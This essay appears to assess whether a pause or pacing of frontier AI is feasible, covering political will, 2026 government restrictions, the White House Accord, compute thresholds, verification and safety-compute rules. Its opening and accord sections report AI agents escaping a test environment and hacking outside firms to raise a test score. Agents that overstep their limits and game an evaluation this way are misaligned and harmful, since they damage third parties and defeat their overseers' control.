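By September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over the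 entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

These are reasons to want more time, which a pause would also provide. Amodei prefers pacing partly because he thinks developers could coordinate it without losing their commercial advantage or the American lead. A long pause that China did not join would use up that lead. Governments are more likely to attempt pacing than a pause because they would give up less. But worldwide pacing would need much of what a worldwide pause would need, including inspections that both the United States and China trusted. If a worldwide pause is infeasible because such inspections cannot work, then so is worldwide pacing.

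### Where the will would come from

Many people who would welcome a pause think writing the agreement is the easy part, and ask why any government would sign it. One explanation for the lack of political will is that voters care more about other issues. A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% may well tell a pollster that a pause is a good idea, but choose a candidate based on prices or health care.

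The campaign group PauseAI argues that the public is already on its side. *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites polls in which almost 70% of people support a pause and more than 60% support a treaty banning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. These figures are good evidence that a pause would not shock the public. But they don't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue, so they are poor evidence that a legislator would gain by proposing a pause.

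It is hard to tell from an election how many voters want to pause AI. In the November 2026 midterms, Americans chose between candidates who differed on many issues at once, so a result for either party cannot measure support for a pause. It is even weaker evidence of whether a pause would hold if Congress tried one.

Others expect political will to come only after AI has done visible harm, for example by taking large numbers of jobs. PauseAI also expects unemployment and accidents to persuade people, and wants campaigners ready to guide politicians when that happens. But this could happen too late, because negotiating a treaty usually takes years and a developer might by then be training a system that nobody can control. An executive order would be faster, though it would bind only one country's companies. In a letter of 4 September posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), politicians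 urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with independent verification, because progress was likely to outpace government action.

Critics of Anthropic object that the company assumes a worldwide stop is infeasible, has never made the case for this in public, and uses the assumption to justify building more powerful models. They accept that governments lack the will today, but the claim that nobody could create it is a separate prediction about how far people can be persuaded. The company's defenders reply that a worldwide stop is plainly difficult, so those who propose one bear the burden of proof.

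That reply is reasonable for a donor choosing between campaigns. It is weaker for a company whose strategy rests on the assumption, because if the company is wrong, its mistake would seriously harm everyone else. Critics who publish draft treaties have shown what governments could agree to, but not how to get them to agree. People who point to the lack of political will seldom say what they have done to test how much a campaign could build.

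PauseAI offers some evidence that a pause is feasible, mostly from history. Under the Montreal Protocol, 197 countries banned the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and emissions of these chemicals have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. About 60 countries have fully or partly banned human cloning without a binding treaty, and nobody has verifiably cloned a person. So governments sometimes give up a technology together. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, and nobody had built a large industry on human cloning. PauseAI also argues that few companies could lobby against a pause, which is no longer believable. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

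### Predictions that help to make themselves true

PauseAI warns that overconfidence in our own powerlessness can only act as a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Leahy and Gabe made a sharper version of this complaint in 2023 about people who work on AI safety. They wrote that many of these people privately wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence to stop, but endorsed milder policies in public because they considered a stop infeasible and worried that calling for one would damage their credibility on smaller proposals. Politicians then heard that even most safety experts did not want a stop, which made a stop look more extreme. Leahy and Gabe told these experts that they were themselves creating the Overton window (the range of policies that people consider respectable to propose) that they felt constrained by.

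They also called this behaviour lying, and readers of their essay objected. One argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that has a better chance of passing. Another doubted that most of the experts in question held the hidden belief, and feared that people would mistake real disagreement for dishonesty. Both objections are fair, but they don't refute the claim about consequences, because even honest silence could make a stop look less popular than it is.

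The belief that a pause is hopeless can prevent one if enough supporters are waiting for others to speak first. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 30 would back a pause whatever their colleagues did, and 40 would never back one. The remaining 30 favour a pause but will say so only if they expect at least 50 members to support it. If everyone thinks a pause is hopeless, 30 members back it, but if everyone expects a majority, 60 do. In both cases, the members' expectations appear to have been right.

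Now suppose that only 10 members are waiting for others and 60 would never agree. Even if everyone expected a majority, a pause would get just 40 votes. Pessimism would be accurate, and candour would not change the outcome. The claim that pessimism is self-fulfilling therefore depends on how many people would base their support on what they expect from others, which somebody could measure. PauseAI and Leahy and Gabe assume that this number is large, but they do not measure it.

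If a commentator with no influence calls a pause infeasible, meaning unlikely to happen, that is little more than a forecast. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to stop, and legislators listen to him. When he says the same thing, he changes the odds slightly, so he has more reason than most people to say which obstacle he has in mind.

### Whether pausing once makes it easier to pause again

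Some people think developers should pause eventually, but not yet. A pause just before AI became dangerous would leave safety researchers with the most advanced models to study. Public patience may also be limited, so a government that used it up early might have none left when it mattered. And if developers paused and nothing bad happened, people might conclude that the warnings had been false.

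Supporters of an early pause answer that nobody can time a pause exactly, because laws, inspections and negotiations take time to set up while developers carry on, and because researchers cannot tell precisely how dangerous each new model is. Supporters also expect a first pause to make a second more likely. Officials would have practice, the legal orders and inspection teams would already exist, and people who had thought technological progress unstoppable would have seen it paused.

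The Covid pandemic suggests that experience with a measure can make it easier or harder to repeat. Governments came out of the pandemic with faster ways of making vaccines, but also with an organised opposition to lockdowns. People may resist a measure the second time if they remember the first as unfair or pointless, and a weak pause on AI could easily leave that impression. If the United States halted training alone for six months, Chinese companies caught up, and the models of the time turned out to be harmless, opponents would cite the episode against another pause for years.

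The comparison with lockdowns is limited because a pause on training would disrupt daily life far less. Models would also be more capable by the time of a second pause, so people might be more frightened and more willing to accept one. How a first pause affects later ones probably depends on its design, especially whether rivals join and whether the public can see what researchers did with the time.

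Much of the practical benefit does not require a pause. A government can register chips, train inspectors and agree on emergency procedures with other countries while companies continue to train models. Only demonstrating that stopping is possible requires a pause, and that is also the part that could backfire. It therefore makes sense to put the other measures in place first, even for someone who wants an early pause.

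### What the companies and their employees did

The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement on 28 July 2026 asked for roughly this. They sought government help with tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the statement was published and took them as a sign that support was stronger than people had thought. The signatories included an unusual number of senior people, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. According to an early tally that thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These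 shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn and include many people who do not build models.

So some hidden support existed, but it was for the option of pacing, not for a pause. The signatories disagreed about how far to go. One OpenAI employee wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down to survive, while another opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called "pace" a weasel word and would have preferred to ask for the option to stop. thezvi would have liked that too, but thinks far fewer people would have signed a statement with the word "stop". If that is right, the number of signatures depends heavily on the verb, and even a large number for "pace" is weak evidence of support for a pause.

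The statement also contains evidence about ability that favours the sceptics. Its signatories, who work at the companies concerned and are well placed to know, say the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development deliberately. A worldwide attempt in the summer of 2026 would probably have failed even with strong political will.

OpenAI did pause some of its own work that month. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced it to pause model training, although thezvi describes the halt as at least partial. This pause, the clearest case in 2026, shows that a leading developer can stop training and will do so when frightened enough, which supports the view that political will follows visible harm. It is much weaker evidence about a joint pause, because OpenAI was dealing with a fault in its own systems and did not need its rivals to act.

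Altman then said that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt. He and Elon Musk gave up little by approving Amodei's September call for pacing. Karpf doubts that even Amodei is very worried, because Amodei is not delaying Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also questions Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Banks accept resident supervisors because governments require them to, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may be outmatched or end up working for it.

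Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. Such a delay costs money, so it is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than praise for an essay. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, which would make the delay less costly.

### What the US government held back in June

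In mid-2026 the US government twice kept a leading model from general use, and some people described the result as a pause. In May, it had been planning something milder. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report that officials had briefed companies on an executive order under which developers would voluntarily submit advanced models for review.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, it did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers because it saw no other way to comply. The government did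 not publish the order at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so its terms are known mainly from Anthropic's account. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said it did not like releasing models this way. It released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, after government testing and what Altman called "many changes".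 News reports said the White House had cleared the launch, but an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies did not need such permission.

These events are strong evidence that the US government can act quickly against American companies. One order took two of the world's most capable models out of use within a day, without a new law, and a request alone delayed a third. Both companies complied, which is evidence against the claim that the government could not restrain American developers in an emergency.

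These restrictions are weaker evidence that the government would pause AI. Officials limited who could use the models because they worried about hackers and hostile states using them for cyberattacks. As far as anyone has reported, they did not tell either company to stop training new models. A ban on release also differs from pacing, because a company can keep improving a model it is not allowed to sell. A ban may even reduce safety in one respect, since outside researchers cannot examine the model while work on its successor continues.

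Restricting AI once may make it easier to do again. The request to OpenAI came about two weeks after the order to Anthropic, which fits this idea. But the restrictions also provoked opposition. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that the country was departing from its strategy for winning the AI race "at our peril". By July the administration was denying that companies needed its approval, and by September it was praising self-regulation. Two cases are too few to tell which effect was stronger, especially as neither was a pause on training.

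### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers of controls: companies that train frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that laws might eventually follow.

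None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the accord is neither a pause nor a form of pacing. It could still help with either, because auditors who already work inside a company could later check whether it was keeping to a limit. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks already treated it as a success, saying the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

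The accord is better evidence of whether the administration is willing to pause AI. It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their tests. Trump responded with an agreement he called morally binding. The vice president welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). This administration is therefore unlikely to attempt a pause soon.

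That counts against a simple version of the view that visible harm will create political will, since the harm was visible and the response was still voluntary. A defender could fairly answer that the damage was small and that most voters never felt it. We can't infer from the accord how the same officials would react to an attack that shut down hospitals. But the government had shown three months earlier that it could do more, so its restraint in September was a choice.

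### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Better evidence about persuasion would be fairly cheap to get. Researchers could randomly divide survey respondents into two groups, describe the same pause to both, and tell only one group that experts consider it politically infeasible. If support for the pause or willingness to write to a legislator were lower in that group, this would support the claim that calling a pause infeasible is self-fulfilling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 55% to 50%, they would need roughly 1,600 people in each group. They could also repeat the experiment with "pause", "pace" and "stop" to see how much the wording matters, and ask respondents to rank the issue against others they vote on.

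Surveys of legislators would be harder to run but more useful. Each legislator could say privately whether they would support a joint pause with China and how many colleagues they think would support it. If many supported it but most underestimated their colleagues' support, campaigners could bring out that hidden support by encouraging legislators to speak up. If few supported it even in private, campaigners would have to change minds instead.

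People on opposite sides could also study the question together, in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. A sceptic and a campaigner would agree beforehand on what counts as a pause, which governments must take part, and which findings would change their minds. They would then have to separate the chance that governments try to pause AI from the chance that they succeed if they try. They might well find that some sceptics think a pause would work if tried but would be a bad idea, in which case further argument about political will would not address their objection.

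Forecasts can help if they have dates and narrow terms. After the July statement, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic and revised the probabilities for broad outcomes first published with AI 2040's Plan A. Kokotajlo called the numbers guesses, and it would be hard to tell on any given day whether they had proved right. It would be more useful to forecast whether the US government will order any company to stop a training run before the end of 2027, or whether the United States and China will begin formal talks on verifying limits to training by then. Forecasters could test the theory about visible harm by estimating the chance that Congress votes on a pause within six months of an AI incident that kills at least 100 people.

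Forecasters who worry that a low estimate will discourage people from trying can keep it sealed until the forecast date has passed. Donors who need the estimate before then would have to see it in confidence.

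## Compute limits put to the tests

Governments that want to pause or slow AI development need a rule that developers can follow and inspectors can check. Most proposals set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody can test the model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status |
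|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Ended in January 2025 |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Draft |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | A ban | Draft |

President Biden signed the American order in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which is good evidence that a new president can remove a reporting rule in a day. The order had little time to affect anyone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It puts the number of publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP at two in April 2025, three months after the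 order ended. The order's history is therefore poor evidence of whether reporting rules work.

The draft treaty is much stricter. Its ban would have covered two models that their developers gave away in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

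### Counting the operations in a training run

People outside a company usually estimate training compute from the size of the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes in training. For each token, the model uses each weight in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, so the total is about six operations per weight for each token.

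Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, guessed the inputs for a model in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov suggested about 450 billion weights, counting only those the model uses for any one token, and 60 training tokens per weight. That makes 27 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

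Such a model's estimated compute would be seven times the EU's threshold and 73 times the limit above which the treaty bans training, but the American order would not have covered the model because the estimate is below 10^26 FLOP.

The arithmetic is easy, but companies keep the inputs secret. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the same model, and cut the estimate to about a quarter of that only after Anthropic disclosed something about the model's training. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a 10^26 threshold.

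Inspectors who know the hardware can estimate compute from the chips instead. In an example from *my picture of the present in ai*, 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips run for three months. Each can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second but achieves only 40% of that in practice, so the total is about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This counts operations on 8-bit numbers. With more precise 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs about half as many operations a second, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips perform less than a quarter as many. An inspector who knows the chips and the dates but not the number format could be wrong by a factor of two to four. A treaty would have to specify which format it counts, or how to convert between them.

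### What inspectors could check today

Compute can be counted if developers open their records, but rival governments would also want to know that the records are true and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how they could check, drawing on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared training runs happened as described and that the resulting models have the properties a rule requires. They would also have to account for everything that known data centres do and make sure that nobody is using hidden ones.

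The study proposes six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people:

- **Security features in AI chips** would record what each chip has done.
- **Network taps** would intercept the data that chips send each other, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- **Sensors** such as power meters would show how much computing a data centre had done, and inspectors would rerun parts of the declared training to see whether it accounts for the total.
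- **Whistleblower programmes** would protect and reward staff who report violations.
- **Interviews** with staff might expose inconsistent stories.
- **Intelligence agencies** would look for violations with their usual methods.

The six layers are largely independent. Baker and colleagues think each could verify compliance on its own once complete, in which case a cheater would have to defeat all six.

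Only the layers that rely on people are nearly ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, which fits Ansari's low ratings for on-chip meters. For example, nobody yet has reliable tests for code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. The layers that rely on people are weaker when fewer people know about a violation or when those people are more loyal. A project with thousands of staff is likely to include someone who would report a violation, but a project with twenty may not.

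Size also determines how easily a government could hide the chips. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a few companies make nearly all of them, so purchases leave records. Large clusters need a lot of electricity. The table below shows what a three-month training run would take, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, costs about $31,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the building's other equipment. The price comes from Scher and colleagues, and the power figure comes from the example of 200,000 chips, which would need about 300 megawatts.

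| Training run | Chips | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $1 billion | 47 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | $10 million | 0.5 megawatts |

A government would struggle to hide 32,000 chips from satellites, electricity companies and its rivals' spies. But it could put 320 in an ordinary office building, where they would use about as much electricity as 400 American homes. The difficulty of hiding large data centres therefore supports a limit of 10^26 much better than the limit in the draft treaty.

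Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would help a lot in enforcing the ban. They would reach 10^22 in only 18 days, so it would help much less in enforcing the monitoring threshold. A group could also link 20 sites of 16 chips over the internet, each small enough to escape monitoring. That would probably be slower than one cluster, but inspectors would have to look for scattered chips as well as buildings full of them.

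Both of the treaty's thresholds are technically possible in the weak sense that no hard constraint rules them out. But rivals would trust a ban at 10^24 only with better tools or a very thorough search for existing chips.

### A limit that holds and still fails

Even if the search succeeds and nobody trains above the limit, models may still become more capable, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

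Estimates of the speed differ. The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from many tests on one scale and estimated a factor of about six. The difference matters more each year:

| Years from now | FLOP to match a 10^26 model of today, at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
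| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A developer that obeyed the treaty would therefore need about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one, to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last for decades if necessary, but without their restrictions on research, its central compute limit would stop being effective within a decade.

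Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A regulator could plan for a steady decline in the operations needed, but could not predict when the next jump would come.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took considerably less. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. The American order of 2023 would therefore have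 missed most of the 2026 models from one of the leading developers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about current law, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). When Anthropic supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point. McCandlish now says that a rule based on 10^26 alone can miss capable models and failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it believes it trains more efficiently. A company that asks for a rule likely to burden it more than others is fairly credible, although Anthropic can't see its rivals' figures and may be wrong about them.

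backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, since smaller and less visible clusters may already be enough for dangerous models. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If a leading model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods have cut that by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. By this reasoning the news is bad for a threshold of 10^26 and much less bad for a ban at 10^24, which leaves a gap of a hundred. But the gap is closing, and nobody knows where the danger starts.

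Kumar and Manning worry that compute thresholds will cover too many models, not too few as the disclosure might suggest. They projected how much compute developers will use for AI in total, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
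|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast uses a public database that leaves out many smaller models, which would make the counts too low. It also uses outside estimates of training compute, and if people have overestimated other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's, the counts are too high. Even if the counts are off, growing computing power can push many ordinary models over a fixed limit while better algorithms keep some of the most capable models below it. A regulator with a fixed staff could then spend its time on the wrong models.

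Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This keeps the regulator's workload stable, at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. However, the threshold rises whenever somebody trains a larger model, when it should fall as algorithms improve. It would therefore be useless as a limit on compute, though it is a reasonable way to choose which models to inspect.

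### Lower thresholds, fewer chips or tests of ability

The simplest reply is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025) suggest that an expert panel could do this regularly, and note that the European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law. The panel would look for models that reach a given score on broad tests with less compute than before, and lower the limit to match.

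Lowering the treaty's limit as fast as algorithms improve works for a few years at most. Suppose the limit starts at 10^24 operations. One H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 useful operations in a year. A single chip running for a year could exceed the limit after about four years at the slower rate of progress, or after two and a half at the faster rate. By then inspectors would have to monitor individual machines, and Scher and colleagues say it would be wrong to monitor ordinary people's computers even if it were possible.

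Governments could also limit the supply of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas, export controls and licences. A smaller stock of chips would restrict every use, including attempts to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some innovations require training large models, while others, such as better ways of dividing work among chips, require many chips for a short time. Scarcity could therefore slow the erosion. But it would also raise the price of running existing models for hospitals, schools and everyone else who uses them. Scher and colleagues chose to leave existing chips in use partly for this reason. They accept that a country that broke the treaty could then build a dangerous model quickly. It might need a decade or more if the world had dismantled its chips and chip factories.

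It is uncertain how much a compute limit would slow research now that AI does some of it. McCandlish expects AI to speed up work on algorithms even if training runs do not grow much. A ban on training would still let developers run the models they already have, and those models could look for more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. A treaty signed in 2027 might need those controls from the start.

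The remaining reply is to limit what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would still apply if someone found a way to reach the same loss with fewer chips.

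Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) explains that loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. Developers under a limit on loss could do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan fears would create new safety problems.

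Trends in loss are hard to interpret too. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on part of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital notes that scores on tests of ability did not speed up as much. A factor of six a year may now be too low if better algorithms caused most of the faster fall, but the figures are little evidence of erosion if larger training runs caused it.

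Anthropic would instead combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the next model's development AI carries out. These are more closely related to the danger than a FLOP count is. But Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, and developers can run them only on a model they have already trained. It therefore seems best to use compute to decide which projects need inspection before they start, and tests during training to decide whether they may continue. A low compute threshold does less damage if crossing it leads to an inspection rather than a ban.

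### Who would adopt which limit

Governments have already tried the milder rules. The EU's threshold is law, and the United States had a reporting rule for almost 15 months. Governments are far less likely to try the treaty, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They say that under it the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might reveal secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses.

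They offer two reasons to think this could change. Leaders might come to share their view of the risk, and governments could start with easier steps, such as sharing information, before moving towards the full treaty. A sudden change has some precedent. Baker and colleagues mention the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which rival powers cooperated fairly quickly. They add that even frightened states may cooperate only if they can check on each other.

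Even a modest change in the compute threshold meets resistance. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks attacked a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late November 2026, after Amodei called for federal legislation. Sacks said the threshold was about a hundred times below the compute of leading models and would help richer developers by burdening smaller ones. Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut the comparison, since most of its 2026 models had taken less than a tenth of the 10^27 FLOP that Sacks assumed. The concern about small developers is more serious, but legislators can address it by exempting companies that spend little on AI.

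The choice of limit thus affects all the probabilities. A limit of 10^26 is fairly easy to check and enact, but many of the models that matter are already below it. A limit of 10^24 would stop them, at least for a few years, but it is harder to check and far less likely to become law. Someone who calls compute limits feasible may be thinking of 10^26, while someone who calls them infeasible may be thinking of 10^24.

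### Reserving a share of compute for safety

In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a different kind of rule, which would require each leading developer to devote at least a fixed percentage of its computing power to alignment research. The company could comply by letting outside safety organisations run its models, or by doing its own safety research and publishing all of it. Hubinger insisted on outsiders or publication because a company gains little advantage over its rivals from research they can read.

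Hubinger considers this easier to verify and enforce than other ways of slowing down. Companies know what they use their chips for, and so do many employees, who could report a violation. The percentage would not go out of date as algorithms improve. The rule also does not depend on finding hidden chips abroad, at least if it applies only to American companies that are well ahead.

The claim about knowledge has some support. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. Proving such figures is harder than publishing them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, studied the reverse rule, a cap on the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. Under their scheme, companies would log every job with its owner, chips and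 purpose, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals every two weeks for an outside auditor to check.

Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies could rent chips elsewhere or label capability research as something else. They think stronger auditing could keep the error around 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that had to reserve 10% for safety might reserve only 4% without being detected. They also admit that capability research is hard to define exactly. Hubinger's rule partly avoids this problem, because an auditor can more easily check whether a company published a result or gave an outside group access than whether a project counts as safety research. A company could still choose weak partners or publish work of little value. Hubinger concedes that some gaming is likely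 but argues that even wasted compute would slow the company down.

How much a safety compute requirement would slow a company depends on which work the compute is taken from. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company uses 66% of its compute to develop more capable models. If it had to give 20% to safety and took all of it from that work, 46% would remain. But if its total compute grew by 4.1 times a year, the median in Kumar and Manning's forecast for the whole industry, it would make up the loss in about three months. If it took the 20% from the compute that serves customers instead, development would not slow. A cap that cut development compute from 66% to 20% of the total would delay development by about ten months at the same growth rate, and the company could not avoid the delay by serving fewer customers.

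Critics of the proposal therefore object that it achieves too little. One wrote that even a rough plan to campaign for a worldwide stop would be more useful. A defender replied that the aim is to finish the safety work before dangerous AI arrives, and that a policy can help by speeding up safety work or slowing down AI development. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is three years away and reliable safety methods are five years away. If Hubinger's rule cut the pace of AI development by a fifth, dangerous AI would be 3.75 years away. Doubling the pace of safety research would produce reliable methods before then, in 2.5 years. Speeding it up by only a fifth would take a little over four years, which is too late. The defence depends on how much more safety researchers could do with more compute, which nobody has measured. Those who think the field mainly lacks ideas expect extra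 compute to help little.

The rule is more likely to be tried than the treaty, because one country could adopt it and companies could keep selling their models. In December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill of this kind, SB 27, in California. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research and development. It would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. The spending test exempts the small developers that Sacks worries about, and the compute threshold only determines which companies the bill covers.

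## Interpretability targets put to the tests

AI companies are already trying to make interpretability work, whereas governments may never try the strictest compute limits. OpenAI has held talks about buying or partnering with the interpretability start-up Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The chance of an attempt is therefore close to 1, and nearly all the doubt is about whether the research will succeed.

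### The goal for 2027

The best-known target dates from April 2025, when Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The same essay also contains a forecast, which is easy to confuse with this goal. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. A company can sensibly adopt a goal it will probably miss, but it would be foolish to bet strongly on reaching it. The goal's earlier date seems to reflect when developers would need the tools, because Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

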